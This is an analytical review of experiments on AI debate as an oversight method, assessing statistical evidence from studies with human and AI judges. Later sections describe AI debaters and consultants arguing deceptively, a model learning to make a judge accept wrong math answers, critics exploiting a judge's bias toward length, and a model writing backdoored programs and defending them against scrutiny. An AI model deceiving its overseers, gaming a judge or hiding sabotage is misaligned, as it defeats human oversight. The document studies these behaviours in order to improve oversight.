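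Putting a negative result in the title also makes scientific sense. Researchers often leave such results unpublished, and a neutral title makes them hard to find. In a comment on Bowman's post, Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, called the single-turn result a good foundation for work on more sophisticated protocols and regretted that people don't normally publish early-stage and negative results.

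Bowman also drew limited conclusions from the results. The post describes the single-turn finding as "a very slight update" towards thinking debate difficult to use in practice, too slight to change most readers' views. After the follow-up, Bowman called its results negative but wrote that the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate", though not on this task or with such limited time and discussion. Giving up on debate because of the two studies would go further than the researchers themselves did.

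The researchers say the task may have been a poor one for debate. When they examined the arguments in the two-turn study, they found that some questions had one right answer and one plainly false one. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible but one was better. They suspected that these interpretive questions made the setting especially difficult. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments on long texts, replied to Bowman that people often cannot explain why a passage seems to imply something, so they have little to show a judge.

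The defence succeeds for the single-turn study. The estimate is in the direction of harm, and the interval excludes nearly all worthwhile gains, so a reader who takes "does not help" literally will be right about that set-up. The paper should still have reported the interval, which would have taken minutes to calculate, and the title would have been better if it had mentioned the time limit.

The two-turn title is harder to justify. It accurately describes what 13 selected judges did, but a claim about two-turn debate needs an interval narrow enough to exclude benefits that would matter, and the paper reports only a nonsignificant result. The strongest support for the title comes from the earlier single-turn experiment, which used the same collection of questions and the same opening arguments and had already made a benefit from those arguments unlikely. Someone who believed that result had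 good reason to expect little from the follow-up, and the follow-up gave them no reason to expect more.

The two-turn study added little to the evidence from the other study. An average weighted by precision gives it about an eighth of the weight, and including it moves the combined estimate by roughly a tenth of a point. The calculation ignores clustering and the many differences between the experiments, so the exact fraction means little, but the imbalance is large. The studies also shared opening arguments, which makes them less independent than two separate publications would suggest. If those arguments were unhelpful for some reason peculiar to their writers, the problem affected both studies.

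None of this is clear from the titles. The workshop's web page lists the follow-up as *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, which differs from its predecessor's title only in the number of turns and a hyphen. Later authors tend to cite the two papers together. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite both for the claim that short debates fail to improve accuracy on QuALITY. They then report that debate raised their own human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on a different task (p = 0.028).

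The two-turn abstract similarly says that previous research "has shown" a single turn of arguments in this format to be unhelpful to humans. The same team did that research, and a few months earlier had described it as a limited case study whose negative result might be specific to the task set-up.

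## The 2023 human debate study and its claim about debater skill

After the two negative results of 2022, the New York University group changed several conditions that might have made debate less effective. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, let them question the debaters, and set no limit on the number of rounds. In their main result, judges were 84% accurate with debates between people and 74% accurate with consultancy, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

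The abstract also claims that as debaters become more skilled, debate improves and consultancy gets worse. If true, this would matter more than the 10-point difference, because the case for debate depends on what happens as AI systems become more capable. But every direct comparison of accuracy behind the claim is nonsignificant, and the better evidence for it comes from elsewhere in the paper and from later studies.

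### Nineteen people, one AI model and 413 sessions

The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, where every untimed reader had answered correctly but most readers given 45 seconds with the story had answered wrongly. The judge saw one right answer and one wrong one. Prior knowledge was of almost no use because the stories are fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

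A debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the interface marked as genuine. A consultant, working alone, had double both limits. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer would score −1, and one who was immediately certain of the right answer would score 0.

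Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal reasoning. In two of the four conditions, the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always people.

| | Human debaters or consultant | GPT-4 as debaters or consultant |
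|---|---|---|
| Debate | 130 of 154 correct (84%) | 68 of 87 correct (78%) |
| Consultancy | 71 of 96 correct (74%) | 61 of 76 correct (80%) |
| Debate minus consultancy | +10.5 points | −2.1 points |

Michael and colleagues give the number of sessions and rounded percentages, and the counts of correct answers are reconstructed from these. In three cells, only one whole number fits the percentage. In the fourth, human debate, more than one fits, so the count comes from the paper's table of errors, whose percentages fit 24 mistaken judgments. All intervals in the rest of this account of the study are rough calculations from these counts or other rounded figures, and they treat sessions as independent unless otherwise noted.

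### How firm the 10-point gain is

The reported p-value for human debate against human consultancy is 0.04, and the reconstructed counts give the same value. The estimated gain is 10.5 points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about +21. The p-value is below 0.05 although the interval touches zero because the usual test of two proportions estimates the standard error as if both accuracies were equal, while the interval does not. The two methods nearly always agree, and disagree here only because the result is so close to the 0.05 threshold. If one more debate had ended in a wrong judgment, the same test would have given p = 0.06.

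That would hardly have changed the evidence. With either p-value, the data favour a benefit from debate, but its size is very uncertain and could be anywhere from negligible to twice the reported figure. The reported figure may also be too high, because only an observed gain of about 10 points or more could reach significance in a study of this size.

The independence assumption is also a problem. Two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. By subtraction, the other judges were right in 94 of 118, or 80%. Picking out the two best judges afterwards is unfair, so this doesn't show that 80% is the true figure, but it does show how much the average can depend on who happened to be judging.

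In an appendix, Michael and colleagues first checked whether sessions that share a story or a question tend to turn out alike. If so, outcomes would vary less among those sessions than across the whole condition. They found little sign of this. In human debate, for instance, the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories. The check is reassuring but weak, because there were on average fewer than three human debates per story and only about one and a half per question.

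The second, more useful check is a logistic model in which each judge has an overall level of skill and can also be better or worse in particular conditions. In this model, the difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant (p = 0.0487). The model has no terms for debaters, stories or questions, so it corrects only for clustering by judge, though that is probably the most important kind.

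Debate's advantage in efficiency is much clearer. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies 4.0, a difference of 1.3 rounds with an interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in human debate and −1.24 in human consultancy. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily and deducts points for every extra round, so judges in consultancy did worse than the −1 they could have had by stopping immediately at 50% confidence, even though they chose the right answer three-quarters of the time.

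The evidence that debate helped these judges is therefore fairly good. The accuracy result alone is borderline, but both it and the shorter sessions favor debate.

### "No difference" when GPT-4 did the arguing

With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, accuracy was 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy. In the introduction, Michael and colleagues write that "we find no difference between debate and consultancy" in this setting. The results section is worded more carefully, describing the two accuracies as similar and reporting no significant difference between the AI conditions and either human condition.

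The estimated effect of debate with GPT-4 is −2.1 points, with an interval from about −15 to +10. The 10.5-point gain observed with human debaters is right at the upper end. A gain or loss of 5 points would matter, and both are well inside the interval.

With only 163 AI sessions, the study was unlikely to establish whether debate with GPT-4 raises accuracy. The smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting was about 18 percentage points. If the true effect had been 10 points, the chance of a significant result would have been only about 40%.

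The introduction then suggests two reasons why AI debate may not have worked better, but explaining a failure is premature because the data cannot show that AI debate failed to help. GPT-4 may not yet have matched people at deception and argument, or the researchers may not have optimised its prompts enough. Both suggestions are sensible, and the transcripts support them. GPT-4 supplied 127 characters of new quotation per round of debate, compared with 362 from human debaters. Of what GPT-4 quoted, 35% repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. On a five-point scale for engaging with their opponents' arguments, judges rated AI debaters at 1.6 and human debaters at 2.5.

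A few months later, a similar experiment with AI debaters did find an advantage for debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) again used QuALITY questions and hid the stories from the judges. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model call picked the most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. The difference was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048).

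This result shows that "no difference" was a poor guide to what AI debaters could do, even on the same kind of question. The 10-point gain is almost the same size as the one Michael and colleagues found with people. It does not show that the 2023 result was a false negative, because the model was newer, the selection of arguments was probably important, and the researchers had spent five weeks refining the procedure with their judges.

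### Two nonsignificant changes read as a trend

In the abstract, Michael and colleagues describe their comparison of human and AI debaters as evidence that, with more skilled debaters, "the performance of debate goes up but the performance of consultancy goes down". They word the claim more firmly in the discussion, where they write that when debaters become more capable, "the accuracy of a non-expert judge increases".

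| Comparison | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate: human debaters minus GPT-4 | +6.3 points | −4 to +17 | 0.24 |
| Consultancy: human consultants minus GPT-4 | −6.3 points | −19 to +6 | 0.32 |
| Difference between those two changes | +12.6 points | −4 to +29 | 0.13 |

Neither change is significant on its own. For debate, the difference between AI and human debaters is also nonsignificant in the paper's logistic model (p = 0.26). The model includes no such test for consultancy, because it compares every condition with human debate.

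The last row, the interaction, matters most because the claim is that skill affects the two protocols differently. The interaction is 12.6 points, whether calculated as the difference between the two changes or as the difference between a gain of 10.5 points with people and a loss of 2.1 with GPT-4. So the data do not establish that debate responds to skill differently from consultancy, or that debate works with people and not with GPT-4, since both claims rest on the same comparison.

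With 413 sessions, the study had 80% power to detect an interaction only if it was about 23 points or larger. Detecting an interaction of 12.6 points with the same power would have required about 1,400 sessions, divided in the same proportions.

The paper treats its nonsignificant results inconsistently. It takes a 2-point difference between the AI conditions as no difference, and 6-point differences between human and AI conditions as a trend. The 6-point differences are larger, but both are only about one standard error from zero, which is unremarkable if skill makes no difference.

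In the paper's defence, the theory of debate predicts the direction of this result, since a lone adviser has no opponent to expose a lie. The observed interaction of 12.6 points is therefore some evidence for the theory. The logistic model's estimates imply a larger interaction in the same direction. For an average judge, they correspond to accuracies of 86% in human debate, 79% in AI debate, 75% in human consultancy and 86% in AI consultancy. "Weak evidence" would have been a fair description if the abstract had also given the uncertainty.

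The model's estimate for AI consultancy is especially uncertain because judges varied far more in that condition than in any other. By the model's estimates, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right only about half the time with an AI consultant, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97% of the time, so a slightly different set of judges could have produced quite a different result.

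Even a significant interaction would not have shown that debater skill was responsible. The study has only two levels of skill, and the lower one consists entirely of GPT-4 under one set of prompts. GPT-4 also differs from a university debater in ways other than skill, including its training to be helpful and honest. The conditions also started at different times. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added the AI debaters in July, while the pool of participants was changing. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were well practiced at judging human debates but still learning to deal with consultants and AI. That could have made human debate look better than the other three conditions, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the data collection was not perfectly controlled.

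### Human consultants were better liars than GPT-4

Splitting consultancies by whether the consultant argued for the right answer gives stronger support for part of the claim. Judges chose correctly 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They did worse when GPT-4 was honest, choosing correctly 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot an AI consultant's badly executed lie, but may never fully lose their doubts about an honest one.

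The paper does not report the number of sessions in each group. Its percentages for AI consultancies are consistent with judges being right in 28 of 38 honest sessions and 33 of 38 dishonest ones. If the human consultancies were also split evenly between honest and dishonest, judges were right in 42 of 48 honest sessions and 29 of 48 dishonest ones. Judges' accuracy would then be 26 percentage points higher with dishonest AI consultants than with dishonest human ones, with an interval from about +9 to +44 and a p-value of around 0.003.

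The human sessions may not have been split evenly between honest and dishonest consultants, but the paper's table of errors narrows the possible splits. It lists 13 mistakes by judges who could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and 5 that occurred because honest consultants used their evidence poorly. Together with the 40% deception rate, this implies between 35 and 50 dishonest human sessions, and the gap is significant across that range. The data that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released would give the exact figures. Clustering is a greater worry, because judges varied so much with AI consultants. Under an even split, the gap would stop being significant at a design effect of about 2.3.

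So there is good evidence that the people in this study deceived judges more successfully than GPT-4 did. But consultancy accuracy also depends on the honest sessions. If w is the share of judges who believe an honest consultant, and v the share who believe a dishonest one, then with equal numbers of each

accuracy = ½ [ w + (1 − v) ]

On the reconstructed counts, human consultants were more convincing than GPT-4 whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer. Judges sided with a human consultant in 61 of 96 sessions and with GPT-4 in 33 of 76. With human consultants, v was 40% rather than 13%, which lowers accuracy, and w was 88% rather than 74%, which raises it. These effects partly cancel, so overall accuracy was 6.3 points lower with human consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

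The overall figure measures the accuracy of consultancy as the study defines it, and it is inconclusive. The dishonest sessions are more relevant to someone mainly concerned about an AI system that has chosen to lie, and in those sessions the human consultants misled judges more often.

GPT-4's weakness in this role may not reflect its general ability. Michael and colleagues note that it could be a by-product of training for helpfulness and honesty. The group later had the same problem in a project where people who could not program judged arguments about the output of computer code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the researchers dropped that project in its original form chiefly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Both models were stronger than the one in the 2023 study, so greater ability had not made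 models better at defending falsehoods.

### What the mistakes can and cannot predict

Michael and colleagues also read every human session that ended in a wrong judgment and tagged the causes of each mistake. In 11 of the 24 mistaken debates (46%), the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 13 of the 25 mistaken consultancies (52%), the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They argue from this that as debaters improve, the first kind of error should become rarer and the second more common.

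This explanation of why the trend might exist is plausible, and it draws on details of the sessions that an accuracy score leaves out. It is still a prediction, because nobody in the study varied the skill of the human debaters to see whether the errors changed. The percentages are also imprecise because there were so few mistakes. The interval around 46%, for example, runs from roughly 28% to 65%.

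A more basic limitation is that the analysis covers only the sessions that judges got wrong. A dishonest debater who misses a good opportunity usually loses, so that mistake ends up among the 130 correct judgments, which the researchers did not tag. Better debaters would presumably make fewer of these mistakes too. The net effect on accuracy depends on which side gains more from the extra skill, and the honest side's failures alone don't show that.

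The researchers recognise the difficulty. They expect dishonest debaters to improve as well and call for further experiments on how outcomes change with skill. Among the limitations, they note that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, and that such omissions are hard to identify from transcripts. These caveats are much more cautious than the abstract's statement that the error analysis "supports this trend".

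Some of the mistakes had little to do with the debaters. Judges stopped after a single round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, and missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38%. More careful judging could therefore raise accuracy even if the debaters stayed the same.

### Later experiments that varied the debaters

Khan and colleagues tested the trend more directly by making AI debaters more or less persuasive. They created 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each argument was chosen from and whether another model critiqued the drafts. The debaters played a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, which gave each one a rating like a chess player's. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 separate questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge found the right answer.

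This is far better evidence for the debate half of the claim than the two data points from 2023. However, the 20 debaters were based on only four underlying models, and the underlying model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness, so they are not 20 independent tests. The judges in this part of the study were also AI models. The experiment with human judges confirmed that debate beat consultancy, but it used debaters of a single skill level, so it did not test whether better debaters help human judges more.

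In consultancy, Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, which matches the other half of the claim. At the extreme, a consultant who convinces the judge every time, whichever side it argues, must leave the judge right exactly half the time. The researchers included that point when they fitted a line to their results. Because that endpoint is guaranteed, the trend before it is more informative, and whether accuracy falls steadily there can depend on how gullible the judge is.

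In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out that the judge in those experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. They also consider the trend for debate ambiguous among the strongest models, at the level of GPT-4. In their own study, they first retrained the GPT-4-Turbo judge on human judgments so that it would not simply agree with whoever was speaking, then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates.

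After debate training, judge accuracy was 4 points higher, with p below 10⁻⁶. The test set contained 433 questions, and a single debate on each could not produce so small a p-value for a 4-point change, so the calculation presumably uses many judgments per question. The p-value then depends heavily on how the calculation treats judgments that share a question. For consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues found no apparent relationship between skill and accuracy, describing it as "indistinguishable from noise". This does not confirm the fall in accuracy that the 2023 abstract describes, but it does not rule out a modest rise or fall either.

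Their results also cast some doubt on the explanation that better opponents expose more lies. The judge was 77% accurate with debate and 75% accurate when it saw arguments for both sides from consultants who had never seen each other's work. One-round debates, which left no chance to reply, gave about the same accuracy as two-round debates. Training changed the debaters' use of evidence, with the fully trained debaters quoting nearly twice as many words from the story. In this set-up, skill seems to have been more about finding better quotations than refuting the other side.

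Later studies have tested more models and other tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) systematically varied the ability of both debaters and judge, noting that earlier work had tested only a few models. Its results are consistent with the idea that better models can raise judge accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate's benefit depends on skill relative to the judge. On code and logic problems, debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge actually checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate had no visible effect, critic and judge were about equally good. If relative skill is what matters, a debater could become more skilled without helping a judge who had improved just as much.

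In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to measure the value of a more skilled critic separately. One model proposed solutions and another criticised them, and the researchers improved either model by sampling many responses and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but improving that critic made little observed difference. In their summary, the researchers call this a "null result on self-play" and say that the benefits of debate mostly come from a fixed critique. Yet the experiment covered only 28 questions. Further down, the researchers explain that their method cannot identify small gains, and write that their results "do not provide a conclusive answer" on whether improving the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. This later statement is accurate, while the summary repeats the mistake of the 2023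 introduction.

Skill at winning can also mislead the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker AI judge decided whether to accept each solution. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer to prevent this, and they think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules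 restrain them.

None of these later experiments tested whether human judges become more accurate as debaters improve. Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent study with people, but they used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for every debater. The most direct evidence for human judges is still the comparison of university debaters with GPT-4, and its interval for the effect of skill on debate runs from −4 to +17.

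## How forum posts, talks and later papers retold the debate results

Readers disagreed about the 2023 study almost as soon as it appeared. On 17 November 2023 the forum user habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, posted its abstract on LessWrong, a site where many AI safety researchers discuss new work. The study had found a 10-point gain with a p-value of 0.04. One commenter called this a "de-facto negative result", and Julian Michael, the study's first author, replied that it was a positive one.

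### The "de-facto negative result"

The commenter was open about labelling the result negative before looking at the data. Before opening the paper, they guessed that its authors would have called any result promising. On seeing that the authors were academics, the commenter wrote that readers were presumably meant to recognise a "de-facto negative result". They then looked at the data and noted wide error bars, small samples, and a single significant difference among four conditions. They added that they had not read deeply enough to check whether the authors had corrected for multiple tests.

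The error bars were a poor guide to whether the difference was significant. Michael explained that they were 95% intervals, not standard deviations, so they already reflected the sample sizes. Based on the reconstructed counts, they ran from about 79% to 90% for human debate and from 65% to 83% for human consultancy. Two such intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, because the margin of error for a difference is smaller than the sum of the separate margins. Here the margins of 5.7 and 8.8 points combine to √(5.7² + 8.8²), or about 10.5 points, while their sum is 14.5.

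The point about four conditions is stronger. Four conditions make six pairs, and even if none of them truly differed, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.04 or less would be about one in six. Michael confirmed that the researchers had made no correction for multiple comparisons, since their primary endpoint was human debate against human consultancy, the one comparison where they had expected a clear difference.

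A single primary comparison needs no correction for the others if the researchers chose it before seeing the results. They can't have chosen this one at the outset, because they developed consultancy four months after data collection began. But the theory of debate most obviously suggests this comparison, and most readers would have picked it too. If we count just two comparisons (human debate and AI debate, each against its own consultancy), the simplest correction doubles the p-value to 0.08.

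Michael also listed reasons why such an experiment could miss a real benefit. Each human debate took around two person-hours, and the debaters' only advantage over the judge was knowing a story that takes about half an hour to read. A persistent judge could also learn a good deal from a consultant. To detect a rise from 74% to 84% with 80% power, the researchers would have needed about 256 sessions in each arm, so the debates alone would have taken more than 500 person-hours.

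These are good reasons not to treat a nonsignificant result as negative, but they don't strengthen a significant one. When a study this small finds a significant effect, its estimate of that effect is likely to be too large.

"Weak" would have been a fair label for this result, but "negative" is wrong because the interval, which runs from about zero to +21 points, includes worthwhile gains. The commenter's remark that they were "not updating very much" is easier to defend. Under fairly general assumptions, a p-value of 0.04 can multiply the odds that an effect exists by no more than −1/(e × p × ln p), or about 2.9. They also said that the effect was smaller than they had expected, though they had never been optimistic about debate. That comparison treats the estimate as precise, but a true gain of 20 points fits the data about as well as a gain of 1 point.

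### Two null titles as a defence against the charge of spin

Another commenter answered the charge of spin by pointing to the two 2022 titles, in which some of the same authors had announced that debate did not help. Those titles are good evidence against the claim that the group would present any result as positive, but weaker evidence about the 2023 paper. Only two of its seven authors, Vishakh Padmakumar and Samuel Bowman, had worked on either earlier study, and researchers who report one null result plainly can still oversell a borderline success. The two-turn title also overstated its evidence, though in favor of the less welcome conclusion that debate did not help.

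A second author of the 2023 study then added that they and Michael were the two judges who had been right in all 36 of their human debates. They guessed that more careful judges could raise debate accuracy to at least 90%. An exact 95% interval for 36 out of 36 starts at about 90%, but it is valid only if nobody picked the judges because of their scores. Michael noted that the top two had done comparatively worse in the other conditions, though the numbers were small.

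habryka had opened the thread because of a different puzzle. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges only 40% of the time, yet a consultant who refused to answer any questions should leave the judge guessing, and so succeed half the time. Michael cleared this up on Twitter. The judge can see which answer the consultant is defending, so a consultant who stayed silent would look dishonest. The 40% had seemed impossible only because this detail of the set-up was unclear.

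### What Michael told an audience a year later

Michael gave a fuller account of the field in a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He described much of the 2023 study's set-up, including the hidden story, the consultancy baseline and the university debaters, and noted that the result covered a single domain. He said that debate had done "significantly better than consultancy" but gave no sample size, p-value or interval. Many listeners would have taken "significantly" to mean "by a lot". He also left out the two null results of 2022 and the sessions with GPT-4 debaters, in which debate had shown no observed advantage.

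In the talk, Michael repeated a common error in describing the training experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, saying that debate was the only protocol with a "significant positive result" as the debaters grew stronger. The trend for consultancy was not statistically significant, but that does not show that it differed from the trend for debate.

Michael understated the results for debate when he said that Google DeepMind researchers "didn't get positive results for debate" on several new tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task. It found no consistent advantage for debate over a judge answering alone on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Michael had just introduced consultancy as the baseline for measuring progress, so listeners would naturally have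 assumed that debate had failed to beat it.

In the talk, Michael also used these results to argue for spending more on debate. Michael expected debate to need the kind of investment that developers already make in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's ratings. Current models judge and debate poorly, Michael argued, so progress would take many people and a lot of feedback. That forecast may be right, but the 2023 study did not test training. Its wide interval is a better reason to run a larger experiment than to start a training programme on that scale.

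Two years earlier, a careless reader could have used the null results to argue the opposite. When Bowman announced the single-turn result, Paul Christiano commented that multi-turn debates could probably handle these questions, and that if they could not, it would be "a pretty significant update". Six months later, a paper's title stated that two-turn debate did not help. A reader who combined the comment with the title would have turned against debate on evidence from about 13 judges. But Christiano had also written that successful debates might have to become "pretty complicated", and the two-turn debates had only one round of counter-arguments.

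### From "no significant difference" to "ineffective"

Michael and colleagues reported no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued, with an interval from about −15 to +10 points. In their related-work section, Kenton and colleagues presented this as a finding that debate worked when skilled people argued but was "ineffective" when GPT-4 took their place. The data neither rule out a useful gain with GPT-4 nor show that its debates worked less well than the human ones.

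The same sentence appears almost word for word in CeSIA's *Debate*, part of an online AI safety textbook from a French research centre. The textbook adds that debate failed when researchers "tried to use weak LLMs to judge strong LLMs" (large language models), but the judges in the 2023 study were all people. The quoted wording closely matches the title of the DeepMind paper, which the textbook also cites, so it probably merges the two studies. Students would wrongly learn that an experiment with AI judges had failed.

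CeSIA described the 2022 studies better. Its textbook says that single-turn arguments "did not significantly improve" accuracy compared with snippets alone, which is the right baseline, and it mentions the 90-second limit. CeSIA then attributes the result to the lack of any chance for rebuttal. The next paragraph reports that accuracy still did not improve when the researchers added counter-arguments, but CeSIA does not revise its explanation and concludes that debates of limited length "were not proving to be useful".

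The textbook then credits the success of 2023 to unlimited length and to judges' freedom to ask questions. The 2023 researchers had suggested both among their reasons for the different outcome, and Michael called them hypotheses in the LessWrong thread. The researchers had also hidden the story and changed the baseline, so we cannot tell from their data which change mattered. Later evidence gives the textbook's explanation little support. Arnesen and colleagues found one-round debates about as useful as two-round debates, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions preliminary runs in which judges' questions had no significant effect. Both used AI judges, and the second result is a nonsignificant difference reported without an interval, so it remains open whether longer debates and questions help human judges.

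None of the retellings in the table gives a sample size for the study it describes.

| Retelling | Result retold | Wording | Set-up details kept | Sign of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 2022 studies | "failed to significantly improve judge accuracy" | Dataset, number of turns, human debaters and judges | The word "significantly" |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 2023 study, GPT-4 debaters | "ineffective" | Type of debater | None |
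| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | 2022 studies | "several negative results" | Human debaters and judges | None |
| *Empirical Progress on Debate*, 2024 | 2023 study, human debaters | "significantly better" | Hidden story, baseline, type of debater | The word "significantly" |
| CeSIA | 2022 single-turn study | "did not significantly improve" | Dataset, time limit, baseline | The word "significantly" |
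| CeSIA | 2023 study, GPT-4 debaters | "ineffective" | Type of debater, but the wrong judges | None |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026 | 2022 studies | advantage "weakens when the passage is visible" | Visible passage | None |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 2022 studies | "fail to improve judge accuracy" | Dataset, short debates | None |

A related-work section has perhaps one sentence for each study, so readers can't expect a confidence interval every time. Adding "with 13 judges" to the two-turn result would still have helped, and would have taken fewer words than most of the explanations later writers gave for it.

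### Why the record looks more contradictory than it is

Arnesen and colleagues describe the earlier literature as mixed, with negative results in 2022 and a positive one in 2023, but these results come from different comparisons. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had the passage and the key quotations. The 2023 study compared two opposing debaters with a single adviser who was wrong half the time. Debate can beat such an adviser and still be no better than having no arguments at all, because the adviser may leave judges worse off than they would be alone. Kenton and colleagues similarly call consultancy, the single-adviser setup, a probably weak baseline.

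*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers another way to reconcile the results. It cites the 2022 papers, among others, for the claim that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which would mean that some of the gain comes from finding evidence for the judge. The single-turn study fits this idea well, since quotations helped there and arguments did not. But every judge in the 2022 studies could see the passage, so those studies alone cannot show what difference hiding it makes. Comparing them with the 2023 study doesn't isolate that difference either, because the baseline, time limit and number of rounds also changed.

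Carro and colleagues retell the 2022 results as a plain failure. They also interpret two of their own nonsignificant results in opposite ways. In one condition, people read a debate and then answered a related question that the debaters had not discussed. They answered correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 1.0 in both cases, yet they write in the introduction that debate's benefit "transfers across related subtopics" while consultancy "does not improve accuracy".

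The first result's p-value of 1.0 makes the evidence against chance look weaker than it is. The researchers corrected for many tests, and corrected p-values are capped at 1. The percentages are consistent with 52 correct answers out of 89, which would give an uncorrected p-value of about 0.14 against chance. The interval for accuracy, 49% to 67%, is compatible with both guessing and a substantial benefit.

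Carro and colleagues also believe the benefit transfers because people did about equally well on the related question and the debated one. The interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which includes losing the entire benefit. Final accuracy was 57.6% after a debate on the same question and 48.8% after consultancy, but that difference of 8.9 points is also uncertain, with a rough interval from −6 to +24. To their credit, Carro and colleagues report intervals for both transfer results, so readers can see how uncertain those results are.

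### A replication with 40 questions

Two small independent experiments appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In one, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran a minimal version of the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues for about $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role and wrote only one draft of each argument, and the judge answered 40 questions under each protocol. The judge got 16 right with no help, 33 after a debate, and 30 after an interactive debate in which it could ask questions. With a consultant, it got 39 right when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 13 when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

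Fleming had predicted a gain of at least 20 points over no help, and concluded: "My hypothesis was validated". These rough intervals treat the answers as independent:

| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Debate minus no help | +42.5 points | +23 to +62 |
| Interactive debate minus no help | +35 points | +15 to +55 |
| Debate minus consultancy | +17.5 points | +3 to +32 |
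| Interactive debate minus consultancy | +10 points | −5 to +25 |
| Interactive debate minus debate | −7.5 points | −25 to +10 |

Forty questions were enough to support the main claim, because the gain over no help is so large that even a wide interval excludes zero. The interval also excludes gains below the predicted 20 points for ordinary debate, but not quite for interactive debate. However, no help is an easy baseline to beat, because the unaided judge knew nothing about the story and the debaters could quote from it.

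The comparison with consultancy is more demanding, but the post's calculation contains an addition error. It gives average consultancy accuracy as 57.5%, based on 46 correct answers, but 39 and 13 add up to 52, or 65%. Correcting this reduces debate's advantage from 25 to 17.5 percentage points, though the interval still excludes zero.

Fleming suggests that interactive debate scored lower than ordinary debate because interaction helps only when the debaters are more heavily optimised for persuasion. The data do not support this explanation, because the scores differed by only three questions out of 40 and Fleming tested only one level of optimisation.

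### Seventy-three programs and a deceptive debater

Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes reached a much gloomier conclusion from a hackathon experiment on whether debate could expose sabotage. A large model wrote programs, some with a backdoor (a deliberately hidden vulnerability). A much smaller model argued that each program was malicious, the large model defended it, and another copy of the small model judged. As a baseline, the small model reviewed the programs alone. The researchers began with 300 samples, but only 73 programs ran.

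| Method | Flagged, of 34 programs with a backdoor | Flagged, of 39 without | Correct verdicts, of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 14 (41%) | 14 (36%) | 39 (53%) |
| Review without debate | 24 (71%) | 28 (72%) | 35 (48%) |

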